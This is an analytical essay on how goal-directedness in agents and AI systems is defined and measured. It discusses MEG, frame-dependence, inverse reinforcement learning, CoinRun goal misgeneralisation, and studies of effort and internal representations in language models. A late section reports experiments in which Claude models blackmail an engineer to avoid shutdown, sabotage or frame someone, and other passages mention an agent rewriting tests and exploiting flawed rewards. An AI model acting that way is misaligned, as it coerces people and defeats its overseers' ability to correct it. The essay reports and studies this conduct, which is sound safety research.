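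In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or right, each with equal probability, and goes to it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, so the mouse's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The model that attains this level also goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, which requires

exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)) = 0.8

and so β = ln 2, or about 0.69. (The paper labels this model 0.8, which is the probability of reaching the cheese and not the expected utility.) The average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the mouse's actions is

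0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing would give ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, because the best model predicts every move with certainty and ln 1 = 0. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because β halves to compensate. Otherwise, a mouse could count as more goal-directed just because someone had written +2 for the cheese instead of +1. But scores from different tasks are hard to compare. The maximum is log n for each decision, so a long task can produce a much higher score than a short one. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing the goal instead of acting at random.

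They tested this interpretation on an agent that had to cross a small grid while the wind blew it toward a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but 18.9 when the goal covered four squares. That makes sense if the score measures evidence, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of having aimed at it.

### A mouse that avoids cheese

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The definition allows β to be negative, and a model with a very large negative β predicts this mouse perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point this out in a footnote and say it fits the idea of measuring how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident. But it means that the measure can show that the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese, while giving the same score whether the mouse always gets the cheese or never does.

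MacDermott and colleagues suggest a correction for anyone who finds this unsatisfactory, which is to multiply the score by the sign of

(expected utility of the policy) − (expected utility of acting at random)

The difference is +1 for the mouse that always gets the cheese and −1 for the one that never does, so their scores become +0.69 and −0.69. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully models use their abilities on a task, and also gives worse-than-random performance a negative score.

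The sign distinguishes pursuing a goal from avoiding it, but only relative to a utility function that somebody has supplied. When nobody knows the goal, MacDermott and colleagues propose searching a set of utility functions for the one that predicts behaviour best. If the set includes a preference for avoiding cheese, the search assigns that goal to the mouse that runs away, and the mouse then counts as succeeding every time. The search can detect occasional lapses, such as those of the mouse that goes the wrong way 20% of the time, but not a system's consistent failure at its own goal if another goal in the set predicts the failures better. For the thermostat with the damaged strip, a goal of 27 degrees predicts best, so the search does not detect the fault.

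### The marble scores as well as the mouse

MacDermott and colleagues' calculation is easy to repeat for a marble, an example they do not discuss. Suppose someone moves a marble to the left or right of the bottom of a bowl, with equal probability, and lets go. The marble then moves left or right and either returns to the bottom or does not. Its starting position corresponds to the location of the cheese, its direction corresponds to the mouse's choice, and returning to the bottom corresponds to getting the cheese. The causal structure is also the same, since the starting position affects the direction and the two together determine the outcome.

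Let getting back to the bottom be worth +1 and failing to do so −1. The marble always rolls the right way, so the best model predicts its movement with certainty, and its score is

ln 1 − ln 0.5 = 0.69

This equals the perfect mouse's score and is more than three times the score of the mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time. So the equilibrium problem returns, and the sign correction does not help because the marble does better than chance.

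A defender could say that one choice between two directions is little evidence of anything. But the measure adds up the scores for separate decisions, so a marble that someone displaces a hundred times scores 69. A defender could also say that the marble makes no decision, because it could not have rolled the other way. That may be true, but the definition requires only a variable with more than one possible value, and the perfect mouse never goes the other way either. Excluding the marble for this reason would require a separate theory of what it is to have options.

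The problem is that MEG measures only how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. Dennett ruled out the lectern because we learn nothing new about it by taking the intentional stance. But if we count sliding left and sliding right as things the lectern might have done, MEG gives it a score of ln 3, or about 1.10, for the goal of staying where it is.

We could instead compare the goal with the best simple mechanical rule, as Orseau and colleagues do. "Roll downhill" predicts the marble's path perfectly, so the goal adds nothing and the marble scores zero. But "go to the side where the cheese is" predicts the perfect mouse just as well, so the mouse scores zero too. To separate them, we need a harder test, such as putting a wall in front of the cheese and a ridge in front of the bottom of the bowl. The mouse may find a way round the wall, while the marble stops at the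 ridge.

Changing the circumstances in this way goes beyond what MEG measures, which is how well a goal predicts behaviour in one range of situations. In the maze where the robot was trained, for example, "reach the exit" and "reach the green door" predict its movements equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those in Kenton and colleagues' causal test might distinguish true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour, but they leave this for future work.

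Even if we know an agent's goal, we may not be able to predict its behaviour in new circumstances. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. We know that it is trying to cure as many patients as possible and that it has learned exactly how often each treatment works. It then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Given everything we have observed, it could believe that B will cure 80% of these patients and A only 20%, or that A will cure 80% and B only 40%, so we can't tell which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues prove a condition under which past behaviour lets us rule out a choice in a new situation. Roughly, the condition is easier to meet if similar situations were common before.

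### Missing cheese, kinds of cheese and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Several of their objections to MEG use variations on the mouse example. In one, the grid has no cheese, so every path is equally good and wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They conclude that, unless the definition is qualified, it makes any agent goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence.

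The measure already avoids this objection, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any utility function that its actions cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that this result may deal with a related case, a "cheese-craving stone" that cannot move, but they add that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. They are right, but this is not a problem for the measure, because a score of zero means only that the behaviour is no evidence of the goal.

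They are less sure about a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes, since its choices still affect where it travels. The formula gives this mouse a score of zero, because every policy has the same expected utility and so the only model is the random one.

A system can score zero and still have a goal. A cat waiting at an empty mousehole may be after a mouse, although nothing it does there will produce one. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for a goal does not imply that the system lacks it. To test whether the cat has this goal, we would have to score it in situations where a mouse might appear.

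It is harder to say how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that would stop it being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. Experiments can distinguish some of these descriptions, for instance by replacing the cheese with bread. But there is always a more detailed description that no experiment has yet tested. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone could specify goals precisely enough outside toy examples.

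The description with the highest MEG score need not be the one we would have chosen. When the goal in the windy grid covered four squares, the best policy headed for the nearest one. A search over goals therefore found a narrower goal that predicted the policy better, scoring 35.4 against 18.9 for the actual reward. It is also hard to separate means from ends with MEG. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. For example, a mouse that always ends up beside the cheese scores at least as high for being there as for eating it.

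Rajcic and Søgaard infer that a score measures only how well a model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. Dennett could agree that several descriptions may fit equally well and still insist that which ones fit, and how well, is an objective fact. The objection is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to use the score to discover a system's one true goal.

MEG does not work well for the example of two mice looking for the same cheese. If one mouse sees the other heading away from the cheese, its best move depends on whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The other mouse may be reasoning about it in the same way. The causal models behind MEG do not allow such loops. Game theory offers ways to break them, but these require assumptions about whether the mice are cooperating or competing, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible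 decisions. We could give the first mouse a score by treating the second as part of its surroundings and holding the second mouse's policy fixed. But that score might change as soon as the second mouse learned a different policy, even if the first behaved exactly as before.

If behaviour leaves the goal open, we can look for it inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical about this as well. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These did no better than chance. They take this to show that networks can realise the same goal in too many different ways for a classifier to recognise it. But the experiment is weak evidence about goals, because a network that only sorts data points into classes has a function without pursuing anything, at least by Butlin's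 standard. Goals are also hard to find in raw weights. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had more success with the activity inside a language model as it navigated a grid. They could use this activity to recover roughly where the model represented itself and its target.

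## Does having a goal depend on how an observer describes the system?

Someone must choose which variables to record and which goals to try before MacDermott and colleagues' measure can score a system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues more generally that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of choices the observer must make first.

The paper divides Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency into four conditions and argues that each requires the observer to make a choice. The observer has to draw a boundary around the system. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick that a person is using can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Deciding whether the system is the source of its actions requires a choice of causal variables, as Kenton and colleagues accept. Deciding whether it adapts requires a choice about which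 changes in behaviour matter. A fixed policy adapts in the sense that its output varies with its input, but its response to any given input never changes. The observer also needs a principle for separating meaningful goals from empty ones, such as a rock's supposed goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

The paper calls these choices arbitrary, which goes further than saying that somebody has to make them. A person and a person with a stick are two different systems, and there may be a definite answer about whether each has a goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) discusses a similar case from reinforcement learning. In an actor-critic system, the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts how much reward they will bring. Training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's predictions, and the critic to make them more accurate. Neither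 part maximises the actual reward, but the two together do. These claims don't conflict, because they are about three different systems.

Adaptivity raises a similar problem. The paper quotes the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the important question is what it adapts to. If so, "Is it adaptive?" is incomplete, like "Is it nearby?", until we specify a change. An experiment can then show, for example, whether a thermostat adapts when someone swaps its heater for a cooler. The condition about goals is harder to complete because it lacks a test of whether something is a goal at all.

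### Goals that a system cannot miss

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to work out a system's reward from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified a basic obstacle, which is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then earns

0 + γ·0 + γ²·0 + … = 0

so every policy is as good as possible, whatever the system does. The ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, according to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They resolve it for a class of problems in which the system also gains something by acting randomly, so the frequencies of its actions carry information about how good they are.

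*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* uses the zero reward to argue that normativity depends on the frame, and adds the example of a broken thermostat that always brings the room to 20 degrees. An observer can describe the thermostat as aiming at 20 degrees, but calling it "broken" relies on a standard that isn't part of that goal.

The paper treats a norm as a goal that accounts for the system's behaviour, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues treat it as something the system might fail to meet. No behaviour could fall short of a reward of zero everywhere, so that reward is not a standard. The example therefore shows that it is easy to find a goal that fits a system's behaviour, but not that it is easy to find a norm.

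A defender could make the possibility of failure part of the test for a meaningful goal. Jørgensen and colleagues move towards such a test. They point out that describing something as maximising a constant makes no false predictions but also no informative ones, so they define a "non-trivial" agent as one whose policy also differs between at least two sets of circumstances. This excludes a device that never changes its policy, but it still allows the empty goal of maximising a constant, because a device that changed its policy erratically would meet that goal too.

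Nor is it enough that some other behaviour would have failed. Other behaviour would fail by the trivial goals that McGregor and colleagues construct, but the system itself never can. A reward of this kind gives 1 to whatever the system does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use this reward in a proof about machines that try to learn what people want by watching them. People make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to work out both their goals and their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann write

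π = p(R)

where π is the policy, R is the reward and p, the planner, stands for whatever turns goals into actions, including biases and false beliefs. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two.

The thermostat with the damaged strip, which holds the room at 27 degrees when its dial says 20, shows how much this allows. Each of these accounts fits everything it does:

- Its goal is 27 degrees, and it pursues that goal competently.
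- Its goal is 20 degrees, but it misjudges the temperature by seven degrees.
- Its goal is any temperature except 27, and it always takes the worst action available.
- It has no goal, and its planner would produce the same behaviour for any goal.

The third account reverses both the goal and the planner of the first. If −p is the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its opposite, then

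(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

and the behaviour is the same. MacDermott and colleagues' measure met the same ambiguity in the mouse that always runs away from cheese.

Watching the thermostat for longer does not help us choose between the four accounts, because they all predict the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not help either, at least if we measure simplicity by the length of a program in a reasonable programming language. The fourth account needs little more than a description of the behaviour, while the second, which most people would give, has to describe an error as well as a goal. Reversing both signs also turns any account into another of about the same length.

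A system can fail to meet a goal that an observer chose for it. Virgo and colleagues mention a thermostat whose good set runs from 19 to 25 degrees. A thermostat that holds the room at 27 fails by this standard. The problem arises only when the observer chooses the goal to match the behaviour, because the system then cannot fail.

### Interest and description

Bedau considers a simpler kind of relativity, on which a persistent and plastic system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it maintains. He objects, first, that this would mean goal-directed systems could not exist without humans. Second, most goals interest nobody, and there are surely undiscovered forms of life whose goals nobody will ever think about. Third, someone's interest in whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl does not give the marble and bowl a goal.

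The first two objections do little to weaken frame-dependence if a frame is a possible way of describing a system, whether or not anybody uses it. An undiscovered worm can be goal-directed relative to a certain boundary and test, just as an unseen comet moves relative to the Sun. The objections are more serious for Virgo and colleagues, who hold that an agent's norms and beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent. Taken literally, this implies that woodpeckers had no norms until somebody attributed norms to them.

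With a small change, Bedau's third objection also applies to frame-dependence. Describing a marble as an agent does not seem to make it one, any more than caring about it does. A defender of frame-dependence has to reply that the marble is an agent relative to some frames and not others, and that there is no further fact about whether it is really an agent. The same would be true of the woodpecker, so to keep the contrast between the woodpecker and the pendulum, the defender has to explain why a frame that separates them is better than one that does not.

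### Projection, fiction and relative fact

The claim that goals depend on the observer can mean at least three things. People might project goals onto nature, the way they see faces in clouds. Goals might be useful fictions, which are literally false but help us think. Or goals might be real but relative, as velocity is.

Okasha takes seriously the idea that we project goals onto the wide range of processes that Mayr and Nagel called goal-directed. One reason is that biologists rarely use the term "goal-directed", though they use "function" constantly. Another is that knowing how a tadpole develops into a frog does not help us understand how a salmon finds its stream. Psychologists have also found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. But Okasha does not extend this suspicion to all animals. If inner representations cause much of what humans do, he sees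 every reason to allow that they do the same in some other species, given our shared ancestry and similar brains.

If agency is subjective, the wide agreement about which things are agents needs an explanation. The forum post *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* makes this point while accepting that "agent" is a category in people's minds. Its title uses crabs as a metaphor for convergence because crab-like bodies have evolved several times independently. Agreement alone doesn't refute the view that observers project goals onto systems, since a shared psychological bias could produce the same agreement. But such a bias would not explain why predictions based on goals so often come true.

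Okasha is more favourable to useful fictions in evolutionary biology. Biologists may say that a worker honeybee eats other workers' eggs because she wants the colony to raise the queen's offspring instead. Okasha doubts that the bee wants anything. But he thinks this way of speaking captures something that talk of functions leaves out, which is that an organism's traits mostly contribute to one overall end, its reproductive success. He calls this "unity of purpose".

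The fiction misleads when that unity breaks down. The liver fluke, a parasite, causes an infected ant to climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. A biologist who treats the ant as a single agent cannot make sense of this behaviour. It makes more sense with the fluke as the agent, because the fluke has to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. So even if the goals are fictions, the observer cannot choose them freely, because the biology determines which ones explain the behaviour.

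Even if having a goal depends on a frame of reference, as velocity does, goals can still be real. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 metres per second is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both figures are equally correct, and physicists can measure both objectively. This answers an objection by Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), who argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

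Goals differ from velocity, however. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one of the passenger's speeds into the other, but nobody has given a rule for converting verdicts about agency between frames. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* leaves even the mathematical definition of a frame to future work. Physicists who use different frames also agree about what velocity is, while two people who use different tests for a meaningful goal may just mean different things by "goal".

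Kagan and colleagues try to avoid relying on an observer's description by classifying systems according to how they process information. Systems in the first class react without memory, those in the second have memory but follow fixed rules, and those in the third change their own rules as a result of their activity. Kagan and colleagues propose that only systems in the third class can be agents, though not all of them need be. But whether a rule has changed can depend on how we state it. We can say that a language model with fixed weights follows one rule that takes the whole conversation as input, or that earlier messages change the rule by which it responds to later ones. Thermostats are also hard to classify. The paper puts classical on/off thermostats in the first class and "bang-bang" thermostats in the second, although "bang-bang" is an engineering term for on/off control. It may be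 using "bang-bang" for a thermostat that remembers whether it was last on.

Another option is to define agency without goals. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) suggest that a system is an agent if and only if its observations influence its actions and its actions influence its later observations. They call the first capacity plasticity (in a different sense from Nagel's) and the second empowerment. The definition requires only a boundary and a list of the signals that cross it. But Abel and colleagues prove that a system's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. So whenever a thermostat is an agent by this definition, the room is too. Because the definition doesn't mention goals, it gives us no reason to say that the thermostat regulates the room rather than the reverse.

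### What makes one frame better than another?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* leaves open how to choose a frame, but suggests predictive or explanatory power as one principle. Jørgensen and colleagues develop a more precise test: whether a simple description, such as one that treats a group as a single agent, preserves the causal relationships in a more detailed model. A description of the actor and critic as one agent that maximises reward passes this test. Virgo and colleagues mention another option, from biology, which is to prioritise self-maintenance, so that the good set contains the states in which the system still exists.

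Choosing a frame for its predictive power is normative in one sense, because it involves a view about how investigators ought to describe things. But that view sets a standard for descriptions, not one that the system itself can fail to meet. An astronomer who picks convenient coordinates makes the same kind of choice, and this doesn't give the planets goals.

The four accounts of the thermostat, by contrast, all predict the same behaviour, so predictive power cannot decide between them. To conclude that the thermostat's goal is 20 degrees and that it is making a mistake, we need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which we cannot deduce from observation alone. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows just from statements about what is. They also note that people often agree when they judge one another to be irrational,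 and infer that people must share such assumptions.

Their proof concerns behaviour, but a thermostat also has parts that we can inspect and replace. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 27 degrees until an engineer fits a new strip, and the room then settles at 20. One observer says that the engineer has repaired the thermostat, and another says that the engineer has given it a new goal. They may agree about every part and every temperature, and disagree only about whether 27 degrees was a mistake. The dial supports the first observer only if we already take it to represent the temperature that the device is supposed to maintain. The same disagreement could arise over an agent that rewrites tests until further training leads it to repair programs instead. Its developers may have corrected an error or replaced one goal with another. To decide which, we would need another source of norms,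 such as the developers' intentions or the behaviour that earlier training selected, and these may support different answers.

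## What do experiments show about the goals of trained AI systems?

Experiments can show what a trained system does in new circumstances, and sometimes what its internal states track. Experimenters also need a standard to conclude that the system has failed. Some use the reward from training, while others use the instructions in a prompt or a company's written principles, so the same behaviour can succeed by one standard and fail by another.

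### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested them on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

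This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. An agent that gets stuck has failed differently. To tell the two failures apart, Langosco and colleagues applied Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to policies on a small grid. A policy that always went to where the goal had been during training had a 99.99% probability of being an agent, compared with 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when it started anywhere else. The calculation supports the claim that the first policy has a goal, but whether that goal is the wrong one depends on the reward.

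In CoinRun the reward determines which goal is correct, because the game still gives points only for the coin. The correct goal is less clear in another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. They count this as misgeneralisation if the agent was meant to collect lines. But every target in training had been both yellow and a line, so neither the reward nor the history of selection favours shape over colour. Choosing the gem could be a mistake only if the designers had thought about the difference and intended the agent to choose the line.

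Success rates can be misleading too. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

The agents could have learned to seek the coin, since placing it at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. Varying the position was less effective in a maze where an agent had to find cheese. When the cheese was placed at different points within a region in the upper right corner during training, the agent still headed for the corner unless that region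 was quite large.

Agents can also come to treat a means as an end. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key in sight was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar game to test training methods. In the relevant levels, the agent can reach at most three chests, so if it carries more than three keys, it is probably giving keys too much priority. This check helps to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that has become incompetent, though according to the paper, the wrong goal is hard to define exactly.

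Different parts of one system may even favour different outcomes. The CoinRun agents were actor-critic systems, like the one Jørgensen and colleagues discuss. The critic gave its highest estimates of future reward near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it, past the place the critic rated most highly, in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. "Move right" therefore predicts the agent's behaviour better than "reach the wall" does, although the critic's estimates had helped to train the actor.

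The more recent *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how well a description of an agent's training predicts what it will do in a new environment. It covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Testing such predictions doesn't require a standard of correct behaviour, because a prediction that an agent will run to the wall is right if it does so, whatever its designers wanted.

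### Ability and effort

A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Many measures of goal-directedness don't distinguish the two. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, for example, gives a low score to a mouse that often misses the cheese, whether it has a poor sense of smell or little interest in cheese. The difference matters for safety because a developer who mistakes low effort for inability will underestimate what a model could do if it pursued some other goal with full effort.

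In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues therefore compare a model's performance with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully. Their measure is

GD = (A − R) / (C − R)

where A is the model's actual average score, R is the average score for acting at random, and C is the average it would get with full use of its abilities.

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. With five blocks, a random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average, and the tallest pair 17.5 cm. Suppose one model measures well enough to average 17 cm but in fact averages 16. It scores

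(16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5

A second model's towers also average 16 cm, but it scores 1 because, unlike the first model, it measures too badly to build taller ones.

The models had to estimate the heights from noisy measurements, which they could repeat any number of times. To find C, Everitt and colleagues asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, recorded its errors, and simulated the towers it would build with errors of the same size. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with interruptions, such as having a fifth of their actions replaced by random ones or being shown an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

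They tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most did not use their abilities fully, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well short of what it could have built.

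Newer models have since replaced these eight, so the rankings are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful, but it assumes that a model performs the simple tasks as well as it can. If it doesn't, C is too low and the score too high. The score also measures commitment only to the goal in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures only once may then be trading accuracy for speed. Finally, the score doesn't show whether something has a goal at all. A marble in a bowl would score 1, because it reaches the bottom as reliably as its "abilities" allow.

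### A useless key

An agent can also fail because its beliefs are mistaken. Someone who walks the wrong way to the station may be able and eager to get there but have a bad map. Arghal and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking inside a language model as it navigated a grid. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with public weights. They gave it a complete map in text and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. They found the shortest routes with a standard search algorithm and counted a move as optimal if it lay on one of them.

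The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and it also fell as walls were added. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence that the model, unlike the CoinRun agents, was not following a fixed direction.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in 100% of runs. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it collected the useless key in 17%, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. A third version had two equally short routes to the goal, with an unneeded key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without a key. With about 100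 pairs of runs, this drop in success could easily be chance, but the model's attraction to the key is better supported.

A detour to fetch a useless key is a mistake by the standard of the prompt. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it comes from an association between keys and progress in games, which the model learned in training and the prompt did not fully suppress. If so, the detour resembles the habit of the agent that hoarded keys. But the prompt explained what keys were for, so the model may have taken the key as a precaution, in which case we need not attribute a separate goal to it. To test this, researchers could tell the model that every key is worthless, or penalise picking one up, and see whether the detours stop.

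To find out how the model represented its surroundings, Arghal and colleagues trained classifiers, called probes, to predict the contents of each grid square from the model's internal activity. The better probes were about 70% accurate. On average, they placed the model and its goal less than two squares from their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the grid decoded by the probes. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the model's failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

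That is plausible, but the real grid still fits the model's behaviour better. About 87% of its moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues attribute the gap to the probes being limited to one position each for the model and the goal. Allowing several candidate positions produced a better fit than the real grid, but also made it easier for any move to count as optimal.

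The probes also found traces of plans. After the model had reasoned in writing, they predicted its next move 66% of the time, compared with 42% before it reasoned and 25% by chance. They could seldom predict a longer sequence. From the model's activity before it reasoned, they got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance. Reasoning seemed to make the next move easier to decode but the map harder.

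Arghal and colleagues have good evidence that a state in the model carries information about the goal's location. They have much less evidence that this state helps to produce the model's behaviour, as the inner representation Okasha had in mind would. In preliminary tests, they replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activity in every layer at once.

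Rajcic and Søgaard describe an earlier attempt to look for goals inside networks, in which Xu and Rivera (2024) trained classifiers on the activity of models that had received either sparse or frequent feedback. Xu and Rivera counted the models given sparse feedback as goal-directed, so their classifiers could at best detect what they had already decided to call goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard add that a goal may not be wholly inside the system. A mouse may be searching for cheese even if it is only aware of searching for something yellow. A probe that found "yellow" in the mouse would not show whether cheese was the goal, just as the maze agent's preference for the gem did not show what it was supposed to collect.

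### Teaching a model by advice and stories

The standard for commercial language models often comes from a document. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written a "constitution" that describes how Claude should behave and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to make older Claude models follow it in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI agent learns that the company it works for is about to shut it down, and it has information it could use to blackmail the engineer in charge.

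Blackmail violates the standard set by the constitution but may still serve the goal given in the prompt. In one example, the prompt instructed the model to serve American interests, and the model reasoned that it could not do so once it was shut down. On a measure like Everitt and colleagues', a model that blackmails the engineer might therefore score higher than one that accepts the shutdown.

Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a very different set of examples, one twenty-eighth the size, in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice. The model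 trained on advice also did better in a broader audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though few if any of the stories were about blackmail.

Training a model to give advice also changes what it does when it acts for itself. This is better evidence of a general change than a good score on dilemmas like those it trained on. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did train on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. It is less clear whether the general change is that the model acquired new aims or that it learned more about how a character called Claude behaves. In one test, misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the story had a name other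 than Claude. Models also gave somewhat different answers when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that examples of good behaviour can fail to determine which values a model adopts, much as the yellow lines failed to determine the maze agent's target. They trained models on documents that discussed how an AI was meant to behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents had been different.

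How far such training generalises remains uncertain. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests cover a limited range of situations, and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic describes unwanted actions that occurred outside staged dilemmas. Lindsey argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that researchers increasingly need to look inside models to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. Lindsey adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to tell from the text what a model was trying to do.

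### Mistake or different goal?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we cannot separate a system's goals from its errors from its behaviour alone, so the experiments rely on added assumptions. Everitt and colleagues assume that models make a full effort on simple tasks, and Arghal and colleagues assume that the map they decode is roughly the one the model uses. Researchers can test both assumptions. If they hold, we can sometimes tell whether a system lacked an ability, made little effort, misjudged its surroundings or was pursuing a different goal.

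Theories of goals differ on whether the CoinRun agent makes a mistake when it heads for something other than the coin. As with the robot that went to the green door, a theory based on selection can treat the coin as the agent's goal, which the agent keeps failing to reach. A theory based on prediction implies that the goal is the right-hand end of the level, which the agent nearly always reaches. People who hold either theory can still agree about what the agent will do on the next level and how to retrain it to seek the coin. Bedau could give a third answer, that the agent does not run to the end for the sake of anything, because reaching the end benefits nobody and nobody thought it would.

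## Must an agent respond to norms, or only be open to judgement by them?

A standard can apply to a system without playing any part in how the system works. When the CoinRun agent runs past the coin, we can judge it by the reward used in its training, but nothing suggests that the agent registers a mistake. Similarly, a heart that stops pumping has failed, although no part of it compares its beating with a standard.

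A thermostat does make such a comparison, between the room's temperature and a setting. But the standard that regulates a system may not be the one we judge it by. The thermostat with the damaged strip reliably holds the room at 27 degrees, yet it fails by the standard of its dial.

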